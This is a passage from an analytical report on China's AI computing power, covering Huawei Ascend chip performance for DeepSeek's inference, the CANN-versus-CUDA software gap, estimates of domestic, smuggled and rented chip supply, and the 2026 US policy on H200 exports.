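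These figures also lack a matching test on Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that the same model produced 848 tokens a second on a GB300 rack, six times the speed each of DeepSeek's users gets. But the rack was running a single session, while DeepSeek's chips were serving many people at once. The same rack had produced only 596 tokens a second a month earlier, so even a fair comparison would soon have been out of date.

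DeepSeek published revenue per card but apparently not tokens per card. Revenue is a poor substitute because it depends on the company's prices, including what it charges for cached input. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the figures cover two hours on 1 December, which is too short to show how often the system fails.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence that the 950 is practical for inference. A company with a reputation to protect relies on it for a commercial service, at a speed its customers accept.

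### The software gap between CANN and CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and CANN is Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips. Both include many kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation and are tuned to a particular chip. When developers change a model's design, they have to write new kernels for every kind of chip that will run it. For years, developers tuned most inference software for CUDA. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* (Chu, 2026) reports that adapting this software to Ascend took a lot of time and brought slow returns.

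The release of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 gave some indication of how far Huawei had caught up. Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN ran the model properly on the first day. AMD's chip could run it, but produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 more than a year earlier, only CUDA had been ready.

This was a favourable test for Huawei, because DeepSeek had designed V4 partly with Ascend chips in mind. A model from a developer with no interest in Huawei would be a harder test. Nvidia's advantage is also uneven. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference program, could not run V4 Pro at first because a programmer had hard-coded one of the model's dimensions as 4,096 instead of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message without fixing the cause, and for over a week the program could produce corrupted text without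 warning. Nvidia's customers could use vLLM or SGLang instead, both of which worked.

Companies outside this partnership have had more trouble. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, the software vendor Alauda describes running the model on eight older Ascend cards with one feature turned off, because a bug crashes the system during long use. Alauda also reports that the system reused none of its earlier results when prompts began with the same text. It attributes this to the model's sparse attention, but DeepSeek reached a reuse rate of 97.2% with a closely related model. The chips were different, but much of the difference probably comes from software that DeepSeek wrote for itself.

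Huawei and DeepSeek are now giving more of that software away. Huawei began opening CANN's code in August 2025 and has contributed a plug-in that lets vLLM run on Ascend.

SGLang publishes settings for running DeepSeek V4 Flash on Huawei's Ascend cards, with a target of 50 milliseconds per token. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. In October it released DeepInfer, the framework it uses for its own services, which runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

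Other developers will still have work to do because, as an analyst quoted by 科技日报 points out, DeepSeek has not published all the parts that store earlier results across machines, coordinate prefill with decode and balance the load. Shan and Patel nevertheless consider Huawei's software mature, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027.

### Training on Ascend

The best-documented success in training is Huawei's own. In May 2025 the company reported training Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend processors at 30% utilisation, which is as much arithmetic as about 1,800 processors would do at their peak. The model is similar in size to DeepSeek-R1, with 718 billion weights, of which it uses 39 billion per token. The report shows that Ascend chips can train a large modern model when Huawei's own engineers run the job, but outsiders did not check the result.

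In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Ascend chips for its planned R2 model, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Industry insiders complained to the newspaper of unstable chips, slow links between chips and inferior software. The 950 went on sale later, so this episode does not show whether it has the same faults.

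Reliability is a particular problem for Huawei's strategy of linking many weaker chips. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a group of 6,000 has a failure about every seven hours. The group would lose about 2% of its running time if each recovery took ten minutes, which Huawei Cloud says its 950 service can achieve, and more than a quarter if each took two hours. Matching the peak 16-bit performance of 1,000 B300s takes about 4,600 of the best 950DTs, so the Huawei system would have about 4.6 times as many failures if the two chips were equally reliable.

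The newer results are also relevant to training, because some training work resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones. Writing those answers is decode, so a chip that serves users well can also do much of this work. 董 reports that M4's high throughput lets MiniMax expand its reinforcement learning at low cost.

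## How much computing power China gets from each source

Firms headquartered in China get computing power from four sources: Chinese-made chips, Nvidia chips that reached China legally, smuggled Nvidia chips, and chips they rent abroad. Each chip should count only once. If a Malaysian operator rents an H100 to Alibaba, the chip belongs in the rented total, but if someone then secretly ships it to Shenzhen, it moves to the smuggled total. A year's production also has to be counted separately from the stock of chips already in use.

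No government publishes a count of all four sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without a scheme for identifying cloud customers. Outside researchers work from satellite images, company accounts, customs records and leaks, and have to convert what they find into a common unit.

### Converting chips, megawatts and dollars

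Researchers usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents, which they generally calculate from peak 8-bit speed. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, an Ascend 910C as 0.76 and an Ascend 950 as about 0.5.

| Quantity | Assumption | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Ascend 910Cs | 0.76 each | 76,000 |
| 100,000 B300s | 2.5 each | 250,000 |
| 1 gigawatt of Ascend 910Cs | 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent | 480,000 |
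| 1 gigawatt of H100s | 1.4 kW per chip | 710,000 |
| 1 gigawatt of Blackwell chips | 2 kW per chip | 1,250,000 |
| $1 billion of H200 servers | $243,000 for eight chips | 33,000 |
| $1 billion of GB300 racks | $3.2 million for 72 chips | 56,000 |

The Nvidia power figures are twice the chip's maximum draw, to allow for servers, networking and cooling. The prices come from Megaspeed's records, and the 910C's power figure comes from Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

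Number formats are one source of error in comparing computing power. A B300 counts as 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5 when measured by total processing performance (TPP), which reflects its fast 4-bit arithmetic. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) at the end of June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). That equals about 2.2 million H100s if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, but only 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit operations.

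Megawatts are harder to convert into computing power without knowing which chips use them, since a gigawatt of Blackwell chips provides about 2.6 times as much as a gigawatt of 910Cs. A building's power capacity also shows only the most it could run. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total capacity of China's data centres at more than 24 gigawatts and finds that published estimates differ 15-fold. Much of that capacity may run ordinary servers.

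The number of chips a given sum buys depends on what the price includes. Downing reported in November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 26,000 chips if each rack holds 72, but fewer than 3,000 if each holds a single eight-chip server.

### Ascend production and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It worked out the 2026 figure from the memory Huawei could obtain for each type of chip:

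| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, which Chinese makers can supply | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest part. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, assumed they came from smuggling, and converted the extra revenue into an amount of memory at $15 a gigabyte. It describes the result as highly speculative.

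The total also uses the speeds Huawei announced for the 950, but the main products built with the chip are slower. Using the Atlas 350 card's speed for the 950PR and the SuperPoD's speed for the 950DT lowers the estimate of the year's output to about 780,000 H100 equivalents.

The Institute for Progress has a much lower estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents for Huawei in 2026, cited by Feith in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. That is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Both groups still put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so Huawei's share would be under 4%, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates.

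High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT, whose output it has to share with other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

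Even with a better memory supply, Huawei would be limited by the computing power of its chips. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, because the foundry SMIC cannot match the density of TSMC's transistors. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output in 2030 at 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

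### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, offers a check on where some of these chips went. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images:

1. They left out one of the site's three zones, because it has too few cooling towers for dense AI servers.
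2. They measured the cooling equipment on four buildings elsewhere on the site, and estimated that these could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. They judged that three of the buildings were operating, partly from coloured streaks in the images that indicate moving fans.
4. They filled the buildings with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before each one opened.

This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the operating buildings' power at 170 megawatts and their cost at $6.4 billion. It assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the wider Horinger area.

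Cottier and Bye's 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, a factor of almost four. The satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, who uses them or how many racks are empty. The cost comes to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so Epoch AI probably calculated it from the power, which would mean it is not independent evidence.

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This does not mean that China has 7% of America's total computing power, because a country could have many medium-sized data centres and no very large one.

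### Smuggled chips and the 1.5 gigawatts

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The low figure is close to what indictments and investigative reports had documented. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the high figure depends heavily on how much investigators miss.

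Trade records support part of the total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the conversion table, $3 billion would buy between 100,000 and 170,000 H100 equivalents, or fewer if the smugglers' customers paid a premium. As with the Taiwanese trade figures, some of the gap could come from goods that travelled through other countries.

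SemiAnalysis has published a larger figure. Its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips "reached China", according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would be about 1.1 million H100 equivalents if the chips were all H100s, or 1.9 million if they were all Blackwell chips.

It is unclear whether the 1.5 gigawatts includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. "Reached China" most naturally describes chips inside the country, and the same SemiAnalysis article discusses customs records of servers entering China. But the article is mainly about remote access, and the summary does not define the phrase. The size of the figure fits both readings. A total of 1.1 to 1.9 million overlaps with Epoch AI's range for smuggling alone, and it also fits its median of 660,000 plus about a million rented.

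The figure probably covers chips inside China, but adding it to an estimate of rentals would be unsafe. It may also include chips that Nvidia sold lawfully before the rules covered them. If many of those were H20s, which have only 15% of the H100's speed, the total in H100 equivalents would be much lower.

### Chips rented abroad

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that Chinese firms had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad, and expected this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews, which takes these figures from the South China Morning Post, also gives the institute's estimates for all four sources combined, which are 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. The 2027 forecasts predate the November rule and now look too high for rentals. The institute was using the figures to argue for tighter controls.

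The Center for Technology and Statecraft's figures for rentals inside the United States point to a similar total. The center expects ByteDance to rent 60,000 Blackwell chips there, equal to about 150,000 H100s. Those chips make up most of the 13% of China's remote access that the center places in American data centres. If both figures refer to the same period, China's remote access totals at least 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

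The named contracts are Megaspeed's main orders, Tencent's Japanese deal and INF Tech's Indonesian rental. Together they add up to about 140,000 of the estimated million H100 equivalents, if all of them went ahead. The rest is therefore in contracts that nobody has made public.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a rough ceiling on how much computing power Chinese firms could rent. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents of AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts sales to China, to companies that do not offer cloud services and to the leading American AI developers. That leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. If the Institute for Progress is right, Chinese firms are using about a ninth of that capacity.

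### A combined estimate for the end of 2026

These figures can be combined into a rough estimate of the stock of chips available to Chinese firms, in millions of H100 equivalents:

| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia chips sold lawfully to China | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Chips rented abroad | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 6.4 |

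For Chinese chips, both columns start with the 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs that Cottier and Bye say Huawei had sold by March 2026. The low column adds nine months of output at the lowest rate given by the Institute for Progress, and the high column adds nine months at 6% of Nvidia's output. Both also add an allowance for other Chinese makers, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's production.

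The figure of 0.3 million for lawful sales is Epoch AI's total for legal and domestic supply through 2025, minus Chinese chips. The high column adds Nvidia's reported stock of 700,000 H200s in January 2026. The smuggling figures are Epoch AI's range and exclude anything smuggled in 2026. For rentals, the low column includes only the named contracts. The high column is the Institute for Progress's figure of 1 million plus the difference between the center's middle and highest estimates for ByteDance.

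The institute's total of 4.6 million is near the middle of this range. The true figure is unlikely to be close to either end, because that would require all four estimates to be wrong in the same direction.

The totals are uncertain mainly because the number of chips is uncertain. Smuggling and rentals each add about 1.3 million to the gap between the low and high totals, and together they account for more than half of it. Performance per chip matters less. Tests of the 910C put it anywhere from 60% to about 90% of an H100 in inference, which would change the value of the 907,000 sold by less than 0.3 million. The type of work can matter more than the spread in these tests. The Ascend chips with Chinese HBM that Huawei makes in 2026 come to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output when measured by arithmetic and 1.4% when measured by memory speed.

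Rentals make up 7% of the low total and 22% of the high one. They were also about 22% in 2026 and would have risen to 32% in 2027, according to the Institute for Progress's figures. The November rule could therefore remove about 7% to 22% of the total.

### The January 2026 policy on H200 sales

The same uncertainty affects the argument over selling chips to China directly. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory speed, and the H200 is about a quarter below both limits. Besides having the chips tested by an American laboratory, exporters have to meet these conditions:

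- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports do not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity needed for their chips.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The buyer screens remote users, and the exporter lists any from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

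The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If Alibaba wanted H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, the application would still face a presumption of denial, although BIS might approve the same chips for Alibaba in China.

The cap on shipments could matter more than the performance limits. The Institute for Progress says Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. To fill those orders under the cap, Nvidia would need to have shipped four million H200s to American customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips of all types in 2025.

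### Equal chips and equal supply

BIS justified the change by citing the benefits of American leadership in AI and did not mention Huawei. Supporters of sales often cite Huawei, arguing that if it can already offer something as good as the H200, a ban gives up Nvidia's revenue and influence without denying China much. Jensen Huang has compared the Ascend 950 with the H200.

How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's H200 depends on the measure. The best version of the 950DT comes close to the H200 in memory and in work with 4-bit numbers, but has about half its 8-bit speed. The 950PR, which Epoch AI estimates will make up half of Huawei's 2026 production, has a third of the H200's memory speed. The first chip on Huawei's roadmap to match the H200's 8-bit speed is the 960DT, due in early 2027.

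Chinese chips' weaker software widens the gap with Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

But even if each 950DT were as good as an H200, Huawei could not make enough of them to replace the H200s that Chinese firms want. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, less than a sixth of the two million H200s on order. At the 950DT's actual 8-bit speed, Huawei would need to make about 3.8 million to match those H200s.

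The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites this shortage to argue against selling Nvidia's chips to China. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, but BIS's cap would allow the sale of three million only if Nvidia had shipped six million to American customers.

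On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output if it increased production 13-fold. The council's further claim, that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, is therefore too strong. Huawei would need a hundredfold increase only if one counted just the Ascend chips with Chinese HBM.

H200s would be useful to Chinese developers even though Nvidia now sells better chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that they could use H200s to build training systems as capable as American ones for about 50% more money. It also argues that the factory capacity used to make H200s for export could instead produce B200s with 1.7 times the total processing performance. BIS's condition on factory capacity is meant to prevent this, but officials would have to judge what the factory would otherwise have made.

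Beijing has given little sign that H200 sales will change its plans. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips. At Horinger's estimated cost, that sum would pay for about 3.7 million H100 equivalents, more than four times Huawei's output in 2026. The supply of chips may therefore limit the plan more than money does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that the H200 policy does not appear to be altering China's drive for self-sufficiency. But the orders for H200s show that many Chinese companies would still buy Nvidia's chips if both governments let them.

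Model quality depends on more than computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It says the lag is this small partly because of distillation.
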